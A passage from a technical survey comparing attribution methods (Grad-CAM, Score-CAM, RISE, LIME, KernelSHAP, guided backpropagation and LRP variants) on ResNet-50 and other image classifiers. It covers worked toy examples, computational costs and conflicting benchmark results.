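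| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

Before the ReLU, the map sums to the score minus the bias. The ReLU removes the evidence against the class, which raises the sum to 3. Selvaraju and colleagues keep the ReLU because it helps locate objects. Without it, their localization error on ImageNet rose from 59.7% to 75.0%.

Summing gradient × input over the channels at this layer also gives Grad-CAM's map before the ReLU. LRP-0 and IG with a baseline of zero features give the same result, because the rest of the network is linear. For a ResNet, these methods therefore agree on how much each position of the last feature map contributed. They can differ only in how they trace those contributions back to the pixels, a step Grad-CAM doesn't include.

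### What the last layer hides

Grad-CAM needs no rule for the shortcut because it works from ResNet-50's last feature map, which comes after all 16 shortcut additions. For a 224-pixel image, that map has 7 × 7 positions, spaced 32 pixels apart. Otsuki and colleagues object that stopping at this map may obscure what the earlier layers contributed.

The enlarged map is accurate only if the evidence at each position came from the part of the image beneath it. But in PyTorch's ResNet-50, the convolutions and pooling before the last layer can combine evidence from a window 427 pixels wide, which is wider than the image. If an early block carried evidence from a dog's collar to a neighbouring position, Grad-CAM would highlight the neighbouring position. It would also give the same map for two networks with the same final features and linear layer, even if their earlier blocks had computed those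 features from different parts of the image.

Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer gives a finer map, but the gradient there varies between positions, and Grad-CAM averages the gradient, which discards this variation. Suppose a channel has the values 3 and 1 at two positions, with gradients of 1 and −1. Gradient × input gives scores of 3 and −1, but the average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located a cat and a dog correctly when applied to the last stage of a 200-layer ResNet but failed at earlier stages. They saw similar results with 18-layer and 50-layer ResNets.

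The Grad-CAM map also depends on which point inside a block is chosen. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to the second convolution of a block in ResNet-18's third stage. That convolution is in the main branch, before the addition, so the map leaves out whatever the block's shortcut carries. In the two-pixel network, the equivalent choice would account for 1 of the 4 units of output. Applying Grad-CAM to the block's output instead includes both paths.

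Vision transformers need another adjustment. The usual one, described by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, arranges the final block's image tokens in a grid and leaves out the class token. If the network classifies from the class token alone, the image tokens have to come from an earlier point, as with GradSkip, and the map is no longer guaranteed to sum to the score.

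### Score-CAM

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, keep the weighted sum of feature maps but don't use gradients for the weights. They enlarge each channel's map to the size of the image, rescale it to between 0 and 1 and multiply the image by it. This keeps the regions where the channel is active and darkens the rest. The network then scores the masked image, and a softmax over the scores of all the channels gives the weights:

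αₖ = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ),

where Sₖ is the class score for the image masked by channel k, minus the score for a baseline image. The baseline score is the same for every channel, so it cancels in the softmax and has no effect on the map.

Wang and colleagues avoid gradients because a channel with a large Grad-CAM weight can matter little. In their example of three channels, the one with the largest weight raised the class score least when they kept only its region of the image. They worked mainly with VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers after its last feature maps, so a gradient there describes only the effect of small changes. The objection is weaker for a ResNet, where the score is linear in the last features and wₖAₖ(i)/Z is the exact contribution of each one. Score-CAM instead measures how well the network recognises the class from the region where a channel is active.

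The softmax also makes all the channel weights positive. A ResNet's last features are never negative, so Score-CAM's final ReLU has nothing to remove, and a channel that counts against the class still adds to the map, though perhaps with a tiny weight. The weights sum to 1, but the map has no fixed relation to the class score. ResNet-50's last feature map has 2,048 channels, so Score-CAM needs 2,048 extra forward passes to produce a map of only 7 × 7.

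### RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP

Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. They need no access to the network's layers, so they work the same way on a ResNet, a DenseNet or a mixture of experts. Rewriting a network into an equivalent one can change its LRP map, but it doesn't change its perturbation map if the masks stay the same.

The two-pixel network shows how these methods use the same information differently. Replacing hidden pixels with black gives four possible images.

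| Visible pixels | Image | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First | (2, 0) | 2.5 |
| Second | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Both | (2, 1) | 4 |

RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), scores a pixel by the average output over the masks that leave it visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) also describes these scores as mean predictions. The first pixel scores (2.5 + 4)/2 = 3.25 and the second (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, which sum to 5.75, although the output is 4. A pixel that had no effect would score 1.875, the average of all four outputs, instead of zero, so only the differences between scores are informative.

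For real images, Petsiuk and colleagues draw random 7 × 7 masks in which each cell is visible with probability 0.5. They enlarge the masks smoothly and shift them by a random number of pixels. The map is the average of these masks, weighted by the class probability for each masked image. They use coarse masks because masking every pixel independently would require far more samples, and small changes to single pixels can alter the output erratically. The enlarged cells are 32 pixels wide, the same as the spacing of Grad-CAM's grid, so the map looks smooth but has little detail below that scale.

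Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. About half of the 8,000 masks leave a given pixel visible. If the class probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 over those masks, the pixel's score has a standard error of about 0.003, and halving that error would take 32,000 masks.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2016, divides the image into superpixels, groups of adjacent pixels with similar colours. It hides random combinations of them and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to images that are closer to the original. Each superpixel's coefficient is its score. If we give the four images above weights of 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, the best fit is

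−0.22 + 2.83·(first pixel visible) + 1.33·(second pixel visible).

The scores sum to 4.17, because the linear model doesn't have to match the network exactly. Petsiuk and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 samples, the default in its code. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* also uses 1,000 and penalizes large coefficients, which pulls the scores toward zero.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, is a linear fit with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values. For M regions, an image with s of them visible has the weight

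(M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s)),

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions out of M. The weight is infinite when all or none of the regions are visible, which forces the model to match the network exactly in those two cases. The scores therefore sum to the output for the whole image minus the output with everything hidden. In the two-pixel network they are (2.75, 1.25), the average over the two orders of adding the pixels.

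An exact calculation needs all 2ᴹ combinations of M superpixels, about 10²⁴ for 80 superpixels. *Playing the network backward* uses 80 superpixels and approximates the result with 2,208 samples. Every pixel in a superpixel gets the same score, which can inflate the method's result in the pointing game, where a hit needs only one pixel of the top-scoring region to be inside the object. KernelSHAP scored highest on a vision transformer, at 0.961, but lost its lead when the test used one pixel drawn from the top-scoring region.

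All three methods also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. If we replace them with 1 instead of black in the two-pixel network, hiding the second pixel changes nothing, and the Shapley values become (1.5, 0). Choosing a baseline for IG poses the same problem. The replacement can also create new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that mistakes an oval patch on a plain background for a balloon.

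*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two alternatives to a fixed replacement. One fills the hidden features with values from other examples, and the other uses values that are likely given the visible features. They give the same results only if the features are independent, and neighbouring parts of a photograph are not. The second avoids unnatural images but requires a model of what the hidden part could plausibly contain.

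### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient at each ReLU, letting it pass only if the ReLU was active and the gradient is positive. An addition copies the gradient to both paths as usual, so the method needs no rule for shortcuts. It relies on ReLUs, however, which a standard vision transformer doesn't have.

Discarding negative gradients makes the maps sharper but loses completeness, even in a network without biases. Suppose a second class in the two-pixel network has the score h₁ − h₂, which is −2 at (2, 1). The gradient at h₂ is −1, so the ReLU after the addition blocks it on both paths. The hidden neuron receives a gradient of −0.5 from h₁, and its own ReLU blocks that too. Only the gradient along the first pixel's shortcut through h₁ remains. Multiplying it by the pixel value gives a score of 2, although the class output is −2.

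The maps also depend little on the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph were nearly identical. They also showed 43 people maps of two-object images and asked which object each map depicted. People were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation, and 61% when it was multiplied by the Grad-CAM map. The combined map has fine detail, but most of its information about the class comes from the coarse Grad-CAM map.

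### Comparing costs

The table assumes ResNet-50 and a 224-pixel image, with the sample counts given above.

| Method | Access to the network | Resolution | Passes | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Features and gradients of one layer | 7 × 7 | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | Class score minus bias, before the ReLU |
| Score-CAM | Features of one layer | 7 × 7 | 2,049 forward | No fixed total |
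| RISE | Output only | Blurred 32-pixel cells | 8,000 forward | No fixed total |
| LIME | Output only | Superpixels | 1,000 forward | Roughly the output minus the intercept |
| KernelSHAP | Output only | Superpixels | About 2,200 forward | Output minus output with everything hidden |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradients and all ReLUs | Pixels | 1 forward, 1 backward | No fixed total |

Programs process many masked images at once, so the difference in time is smaller than one would expect from the number of passes. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) gives timings for ResNets, and *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives them for classifiers of remote sensing images. The next table compares these timings, in seconds per image, with those from two other recent studies.

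| Study | Methods that use gradients or LRP | Perturbation methods |
|---|---|---|
| Nishankar and colleagues | Grad-CAM 0.0265 | RISE 0.67, LIME 1.49 |
| *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, ResNet-50 | IG 1.32 | RISE 6.42 |
| *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* | Grad-CAM 0.12, LRP 0.38 | LIME 28.63 |
| *Playing the network backward*, vision transformer | Gradient 0.02, LRP-γ 0.08 | KernelSHAP 6.71 |

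Running times differ between studies by a factor of about ten for RISE and almost twenty for LIME, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. LIME took 56 times as long as Grad-CAM in one study and 239 times as long in another. KernelSHAP took 84 times as long as LRP-γ. IG's running time is closer to those of the perturbation methods because it also evaluates the network many times.

Deeper networks take longer to explain, because every masked image has to go through the whole network. RISE took 2.82 seconds per image on ResNet-18 and 10.34 on ResNet-101. At that speed, explaining the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set with ResNet-101 would take about six days.

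## What have experiments on residual networks found?

Two studies compare a wide range of attribution methods on ResNet-50, with conflicting results for LRP. Otsuki and colleagues (2024) found that standard LRP did hardly better than putting the pixels in random order, while their own version of LRP beat every other method. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that standard LRP-γ came first or close to first on most measures. The studies used different tests, which explains part of the conflict.

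### What the tests reward

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a photograph, so researchers evaluate maps indirectly. They alter the image and measure how the class score changes, compare the map with the object's outline, or add noise to the image and measure how much the map changes.

| Test | Procedure | Better score | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Add pixels to an empty image, highest scores first, and average the class probability along the way | High | Top pixels that form a recognisable region |
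| Deletion | Remove pixels from the full image in the same order | Low | Top pixels whose loss quickly ruins the prediction |
| Pixel flipping | Deletion in larger steps, often counting only the first part | Low | The same, with more weight on the very top pixels |
| Attribution localization | Measure the share of all attribution that lies on the object | High | Maps that leave the background blank |
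| Sensitivity | Add slight noise to the image and measure the change in the map | Low | Smooth maps, and maps that hardly respond to the image |

Insertion and deletion use only the order of the scores. For the two-pixel network at (2, 1), there are two possible orders.

| Order | Outputs during insertion | Outputs during deletion | Insertion area | Deletion area | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
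| First pixel, then second | 0, 2.5, 4 | 4, 1, 0 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Second pixel, then first | 0, 1, 4 | 4, 2.5, 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.75 |

The signed split gives the map (3, 1.5), and the absolute-value split gives (20/9, 16/9). Both maps score 0.75 because they rank the first pixel higher. The symmetric split ranks the second pixel higher and scores −0.75. Doubling every pixel's value in a map breaks conservation but doesn't change the map's score.

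The difference between the two areas also has a natural zero, which is the average score of a random pixel order. Inserting 1,000 random pixels produces the same kind of image as deleting random pixels until 1,000 remain. The insertion and deletion curves are therefore mirror images on average, so their areas are equal.

The experiments also rank negative scores differently. Otsuki and colleagues sort pixels by their signed scores, so evidence against the class comes last. The 2026 benchmark sorts by absolute value, so if three pixels score 3, −2 and 1, it removes the −2 pixel before the 1 pixel. Removing evidence against the class should raise the class score, which puts methods with many large negative scores, such as LRP-ε and integrated gradients (IG), at a disadvantage.

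Localization tests measure the share of a map's attribution that falls on the object. A uniform map scores the fraction of the image that the object covers, and a map that puts everything on the object scores 1. This is a good test if the network recognises the object from the object's own pixels, but if it recognises a boat by the water around it, an accurate map gets a poor score.

Experiments can avoid this problem by using images where the relevant region is known in advance. CLEVR-XAI, which Arras and colleagues published in 2022, consists of computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them, and it records which objects a correct answer depends on. Pahde and colleagues tested a Relation Network this way. But a Relation Network is very different from a ResNet, so the results don't settle which method suits residual blocks.

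A good sensitivity score isn't enough to show that a map is good, because a method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score. Sensitivity is more useful for finding methods whose maps are too unstable to interpret.

### Otsuki and colleagues' results

Otsuki and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, and networks of the same design on 1,000 images of birds from 200 species. Their method uses the z⁺ rule, splits relevance at every shortcut in proportion to absolute value, and rounds the finished map, a step they call heat quantization. Their main score is insertion minus deletion, and all scores are percentages.

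| Method | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Difference, ImageNet | Difference, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otsuki and colleagues' LRP | 56.3 | 1.8 | 54.5 | 58.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 49.7 | 12.6 | 37.1 | 45.3 |
| Score-CAM | 48.8 | 13.3 | 35.5 | 45.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 11.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| LRP-ε | 9.5 | 8.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 5.6 | 6.3 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| IG | 5.2 | 6.2 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

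The results for birds are averages of five experiments, with standard deviations of 1.0 for their method and 1.4 for Score-CAM, so the 12.5-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. They ran the ImageNet comparison once and report no margin of error.

LRP-ε, DeepLIFT and IG all score about as well as a random order, but this doesn't mean their maps are random. IG does twice as well as Grad-CAM on deletion and falls far behind it only on insertion. This is probably because IG's highest scores are scattered over the image, as expected from the noise in a ResNet's gradients. Scattered pixels on an empty background don't look like anything, so the network can't recognise the class until most of the image is back. Removing scattered pixels, however, damages the whole object at once. Grad-CAM ranks a large smooth region highest, so it does better than IG on insertion and worse on deletion.

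Otsuki and colleagues' method is the only one that does well on both tests. They report a remarkably low deletion score of 0.2 and a difference of 64.4 for a variant that uses LRP-ε in the later blocks and the z⁺ rule in the earlier ones. If the network starts out certain of the class, a deletion score of 0.2% means that the probability has to vanish after roughly 100 of the image's 50,176 pixels are deleted. This drop may reflect how the network reacts to small unnatural holes as much as where its evidence lies.

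The new method's scores also varied considerably between images. For 311 of the 1,000 ImageNet images, it scored no higher than Grad-CAM's average. Otsuki and colleagues examined the 100 worst cases and found that the highlighted area was too small in 40, too large in 25 and in the wrong place in 35.

### Does the division at the shortcut matter?

In the experiment most directly about shortcuts, Otsuki and colleagues compared four versions of layer-wise relevance propagation on ImageNet, combining two ways of dividing relevance with two ways of treating identity shortcuts. They measured insertion minus deletion as a proportion.

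| Identity shortcuts | Symmetric split | Absolute-value split |
|---|---|---|
| Receive nothing | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| Receive a share | 0.517 | 0.545 |

The absolute-value split with relevance on every shortcut performs best of the four configurations. When identity shortcuts receive no relevance, only the four projection shortcuts divide it, and the two splits score the same to three decimal places. Letting relevance into the identity shortcuts raises the score by 0.007 under the symmetric split and by 0.035 under the absolute-value split.

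These results favour counting the shortcut's contribution over ignoring it, which agrees with the argument that an identity shortcut can supply much of the output without changing the signal. But the effects, especially the gain of 0.007, are small for a single run without margins of error. The experiment also leaves out the signed split, which LRP-0 implies and Zennit's standard combinations use, so it can't show that absolute values are better than signed ones.

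Otsuki and colleagues also compared the maps by eye. The symmetric split spread relevance over the background, while the absolute-value split kept it on the object but produced a visible grid. They don't identify the cause of the grid. Strided shortcuts could contribute, but both splits use them, so striding alone doesn't explain why the grid was noticeable only with the absolute-value split.

### How much of the lead comes from rounding?

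Heat quantization divides the range of a map into Q = 8 equal bins and gives every pixel in a bin the same score:

α = α_min + Q · ⌊(α_R − α_min) / ((α_max − α_min)/Q)⌋.

Here α_R is a pixel's relevance before rounding, α_min and α_max are the lowest and highest relevance in the map, and the brackets mean rounding down. If relevance runs from 0 to 0.8, each bin is 0.1 wide. Pixels with relevance 0.31 and 0.39 both fall in bin 3 and score 24, while a pixel with 0.41 scores 32. Only pixels at the exact maximum get the ninth level.

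The rounded map no longer sums to the network's output. Otsuki and colleagues demonstrated conservation for the relevance before rounding, but measured their insertion and deletion scores on the rounded map.

They justify rounding by its effect on maps that concentrate too heavily on irrelevant spots, and they measured that effect on ImageNet.

| Version | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
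| Without rounding | 0.442 | 0.066 | 0.376 |
| With rounding | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| Grad-CAM, for comparison | 0.497 | 0.126 | 0.371 |

Rounding adds 0.134 to the score, almost four times the difference between the best and worst splits. Without rounding, the method scores about the same as Grad-CAM. However, the rounded version in this test isn't the final method. Its scores match those of the versions that assign no relevance to identity shortcuts. The paper doesn't report an unrounded score for the final method. If rounding improved the final method by the same amount, its unrounded score would be about 0.41, still slightly above Grad-CAM, but this is only a guess.

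The gain is also odd in a way the paper doesn't discuss. Rounding down can give two pixels equal scores, but it can't move a lower-scoring pixel above a higher-scoring one. Insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the pixels, so under Otsuki and colleagues' definition, which adds or removes one pixel at a time, the whole gain must come from how the program orders tied pixels.

They don't specify this order. Many sorting programs can leave tied pixels in the order they are stored in, row by row. The test would then insert runs of neighbouring pixels together, which the network would probably recognise sooner than scattered pixels with the same relevance. This would explain the higher insertion score, though it is less clear why deletion should improve too. Repeating the test with ties in random order would show how much of the gain is real.

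The same uncertainty affects the comparison with other methods, because the paper doesn't say whether the baselines' maps were rounded too. Grad-CAM's map is already smooth, so rounding would probably change little. IG and LRP-ε have noisy maps with most pixels close to zero, so rounding would put much of the image into one or two bins and could raise or lower their scores a great deal.

### A benchmark with tuned settings

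*Playing the network backward* has the most complete current comparison. It tests VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on 565 ImageNet images from 50 classes, with the outline of each object marked pixel by pixel. It first tunes every method that has adjustable settings on 50 separate images, once for localization and once for faithfulness, which is measured by removing parts of the image. The paper reports 95% confidence intervals and corrects its significance tests for multiple comparisons.

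The paper's own method, the Routing Game, extends LRP-αβ. Ordinary LRP-αβ divides relevance among the contributions of one sign in proportion to their size. The Routing Game first raises these proportions to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, which is ordinary LRP-αβ, contributions of 3 and 1 receive 75% and 25% of the relevance. Lowering τ to 0.5 changes these shares to 90% and 10%, so a lower temperature concentrates relevance on the strongest inputs.

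The next table gives the results for ResNet-50 with the settings chosen for localization. Pixel flipping removes about 523 pixels at a time and averages the pre-softmax class score over the first fifth of the removal. Patch removal does the same with squares of 39 × 39 pixels, but continues until the whole image is gone. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map over 50 noisy copies of the image, divided by the magnitude of the original map.

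| Method | Localization | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Patch removal (lower is better) | Pointing game | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.481 | 5.91 | 5.03 | 0.556 | 1.45 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.549 | 5.17 | 4.43 | 0.789 | 0.74 |
| IG | 0.510 | 5.83 | 4.95 | 0.635 | 1.20 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.543 | 5.29 | 4.52 | 0.727 | 1.27 |
| LRP-ε | 0.603 | 5.14 | 4.32 | 0.775 | 1.25 |
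| LRP-αβ (α = 2, opposing evidence weighted 1) | 0.693 | 4.71 | 4.02 | 0.752 | 0.71 |
| LRP-γ | 0.711 | 4.53 | 3.94 | 0.842 | 0.63 |
| Routing Game | 0.719 | 4.70 | 4.05 | 0.763 | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.664 | 6.15 | 4.34 | 0.873 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 0.553 | 5.99 | 4.76 | 0.926 | 0.92 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.558 | 5.81 | 4.73 | 0.965 | 0.92 |

The Routing Game has the highest localization score, and its lead of 0.008 over LRP-γ is statistically significant. LRP-γ does better on every other test in the table. These results favor LRP-γ for someone who wants a single method for ResNet-50.

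The Routing Game was also tuned more finely than the other methods. The search for settings covered 544 versions of it on ResNet-50, compared with 30 of LRP-γ, 7 of LRP-ε and one of Grad-CAM, so the search was more likely to include a good setting for the Routing Game. A large search on only 50 images can pick a setting that does well on them by chance, but this shouldn't inflate the final score because the test images are separate.

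The gap between LRP-γ and IG is much larger than the gap between LRP-γ and the Routing Game. The 95% interval for localization is 0.695 to 0.726 for LRP-γ and 0.488 to 0.532 for IG. IG barely improves on the gradient in pixel flipping, scoring 5.83 against 5.91 with overlapping intervals. IG guarantees completeness, but this evidently doesn't make its ranking of single pixels in a ResNet much better.

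The "Gradient" row is the absolute value of the derivative, taking the largest of the three colour channels. Gradient × input is a different method, which neither this benchmark nor Otsuki and colleagues' comparison includes. LRP-ε with a tiny stabiliser would be close to gradient × input, but the parameter search gave ε = 0.5 for localization and ε = 2 for faithfulness. Raising ε from 0.5 to 2 improved localization from 0.603 to 0.637 and pixel flipping from 5.14 to 4.91. LRP-ε therefore did better on these two tests as it moved further from gradient × input, although its pointing-game score fell from 0.775 to 0.699.

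The Routing Game's localization score also depends heavily on the stabiliser. The score is 0.719 with ε = 1, but with ε = 0.1 and everything else the same it falls to 0.656, slightly below Grad-CAM. A large stabiliser absorbs relevance at neurons with weak input, which seems to clear the background. The absorbed relevance never reaches the pixels, so the better localization comes with a loss of conservation, which none of the benchmark's tests penalises.

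### Pixels, patches and regions

Grad-CAM's rank on ResNet-50 depends on how much of the image a test removes at once. With the same maps and network, it ranks last in the table when the test removes single pixels in order of score, but above the gradient, SmoothGrad, IG and DeepLIFT when the test removes whole patches. Grad-CAM identifies roughly the right region but can't rank the pixels within it, because its map has only 7 × 7 independent values.

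This agrees with Otsuki and colleagues, whose deletion test also removes single pixels and puts Grad-CAM well behind IG. They rank Grad-CAM above IG because of their insertion test, which the 2026 benchmark doesn't include, so the two studies conflict less over Grad-CAM than their headline results suggest.

KernelSHAP and LIME come first in the pointing game, partly because they give every pixel in a superpixel the same score. *Playing the network backward* therefore repeats the test after averaging all maps over cells of 16 × 16 pixels. Grad-CAM, LRP-γ and LayerCAM then lead on ResNet-50. LayerCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that weights the features separately at each position.

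The sensitivity results are consistent with the account that gradients in residual networks are noisy. A sensitivity above 1 means that slight noise changed the map by more than the map's own size. The gradient, IG, DeepLIFT and LRP-ε all exceed 1. SmoothGrad lowers the gradient's sensitivity from 1.45 to 0.74, and rules that favour positive contributions have a similar effect without averaging over noisy copies. Grad-CAM is the most stable method in the table, as expected, because it averages its gradients and its map has few values.

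A map can be stable without being faithful, as Sixt and colleagues' work on the z⁺ rule shows. In this benchmark, however, LRP-γ passed a randomization test about as well as IG. When all the convolutional and linear layers of ResNet-50 had random weights, the ranking of pixels by absolute score correlated with the original ranking at 0.254 for LRP-γ, 0.250 for LRP-ε and 0.277 for IG.

Changing a setting within one method can also improve localization while making faithfulness worse. Lowering the temperature of the Routing Game from 0.9 to 0.3 on ResNet-50 raises localization from 0.719 to 0.733 but worsens pixel flipping from 4.70 to 5.04. More of the relevance falls on the object, yet removing the top-ranked pixels hurts the prediction less. Presumably, some of the evidence the network used was outside the object's outline or in parts of the object with weaker relevance.

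### How the ranking changes with the architecture

The same benchmark shows which results are specific to ResNets. The next table gives localization on each network, again with settings chosen separately for each.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.522 | 0.481 | 0.411 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.517 |
| IG | 0.550 | 0.510 | 0.458 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.542 | 0.543 | not tested |
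| LRP-ε | 0.613 | 0.603 | 0.592 |
| LRP-αβ | 0.619 | 0.693 | 0.509 |
| LRP-γ | 0.601 | 0.711 | 0.644 |
| Routing Game | 0.685 | 0.719 | 0.711 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.557 | 0.664 | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 0.559 | 0.558 | 0.565 |

The gradient and IG do worse on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, and worse again on the transformer. KernelSHAP, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs, performs almost the same on all three. This pattern would be expected if the difficulty lies in propagating attributions through the layers rather than in the images. The networks also differ in depth, training and normalisation, so the shortcut connections may not be the cause.

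LRP-γ improves the most from VGG-16 to ResNet-50. It is slightly behind LRP-ε on VGG-16 but ahead by 0.108 on ResNet-50. The γ selected in the search was 0.25 for VGG-16 and 2 for ResNet-50, so a setting copied from a VGG tutorial could be a poor choice for a ResNet. Samek and colleagues found in 2020 that LRP performed worse on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, but with settings chosen for each network, LRP-γ localizes objects better on ResNet-50.

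Grad-CAM improves almost as much from VGG-16 to ResNet-50, by 0.107, probably in part because its weights are exact for a ResNet but only approximate for VGG-16.

Pixel flipping gives a slightly different order. Scores are comparable only within a network, because the class scores of different networks have different ranges.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10.96 | 5.91 | 8.08 |
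| IG | 11.89 | 5.83 | 7.93 |
| LRP-ε | 8.61 | 5.14 | 6.88 |
| LRP-γ | 10.07 | 4.53 | 6.64 |
| Routing Game | 9.64 | 4.70 | 7.48 |
| KernelSHAP | 12.82 | 5.81 | 7.50 |

An LRP rule ranks first on every network, but the best rule varies. LRP-ε leads on VGG-16, LRP-γ on ResNet-50, and AttnLRP on the transformer, with a score of 6.43. When settings are chosen for faithfulness instead, LRP-γ improves to 7.89 on VGG-16 and takes the lead there too.

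The benchmark also tested the Routing Game with the transformer on 2,743 pairs of an image and an object class from Pascal VOC. It kept the Routing Game's earlier settings but searched for new ones for every tunable competitor. The Routing Game still had the highest localization, at 0.459, compared with 0.413 for the best competitor and 0.403 for LRP-γ. ResNet-50 had no such test, so we don't know whether the Routing Game's small lead over LRP-γ there would hold on other images.

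The researchers who ran this benchmark have a stake in its outcome because they were testing their own method, and several work at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University of Berlin, where much of LRP was developed. The paper lists every setting they tried and reports the tests on which their method does worse than others. Its code is also public, so others can check the work. Still, the best-performing methods on ResNet-50 are all forms of LRP, and a replication by a group without ties to LRP would make that result more convincing.

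### Why the studies disagree about LRP

In Otsuki and colleagues' supplementary material, a standard LRP with mixed rules scores 1.1 on ResNet-50, no better than LRP-ε alone. The mixed version uses the z⁺ rule up to the eighth block and LRP-ε after that. The LRP-γ in the 2026 benchmark also gives more weight to positive contributions in the convolutions, but it is one of the best methods there. The choice of rule therefore can't fully explain the difference between the two results.

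The division of relevance at the shortcuts cannot explain the gap between Otsuki and colleagues' method and standard LRP either. With the same mixed rules, their method scored 64.4, which is 63.3 points more than standard LRP's 1.1. In their other experiments, changing how relevance divides at the shortcuts moved the score by at most 3.5 points, and rounding added 13.4. Their method still scored 37.6 without rounding and with no relevance on the identity shortcuts, so something else must separate it from standard LRP.

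The most likely cause is the program that computed the standard maps. LRP software can miss additions written as a plain plus sign and can treat batch normalisation in several ways. Otsuki and colleagues pass relevance through the normalisation unchanged in their own method, but they don't describe how their baseline handled it. Canonization may also be a cause, although Pahde and colleagues found that it didn't change the faithfulness of ResNet-50's maps for one common combination of rules.

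Differences between the tests explain another part of the gap. Maps with scattered top pixels score worse on insertion, because the network has to recognise the object from those few pixels, and LRP-ε produces such maps on a ResNet. The 2026 benchmark instead scores LRP-ε on removal and localization, where scattered pixels on the object still raise its score.

The two studies conflict on one point where their tests are similar. When Otsuki and colleagues remove single pixels, IG (6.2) does better than LRP-ε (8.3). In the pixel flipping of *Playing the network backward*, LRP-ε (5.14) does better than IG (5.83). The benchmark used a tuned stabiliser, replaced removed pixels with the image's average colour instead of zeros, sorted by absolute value, and measured the score before the softmax rather than the probability. Any of these choices could reverse a difference of this size.

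Settings and test details affect scores as much outside ResNets. On a ViT-Base network, AttnLRP scored 0.484 on the pointing game in Buratti and colleagues' study of GradSkip, but 0.855 in the 2026 benchmark, which tuned AttnLRP first.

Some negative reports about LRP concern only its simplest rule, LRP-0. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* illustrates the rule's weakness with a small network of three fully connected layers, trained on handwritten digits against uneven grey backgrounds. The network classified 91% of the validation images correctly, but the pixels that LRP-0 ranked highest did not pick out the digits well. Unprocessed LRP-0 maps of VGG-16 were also disappointing. Neither network has shortcuts, so residual addition can't have caused these poor results. They come from the noise that LRP-0 shares with gradient × input. LRP-γ was designed to reduce this noise, and it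 did far better on ResNet-50.
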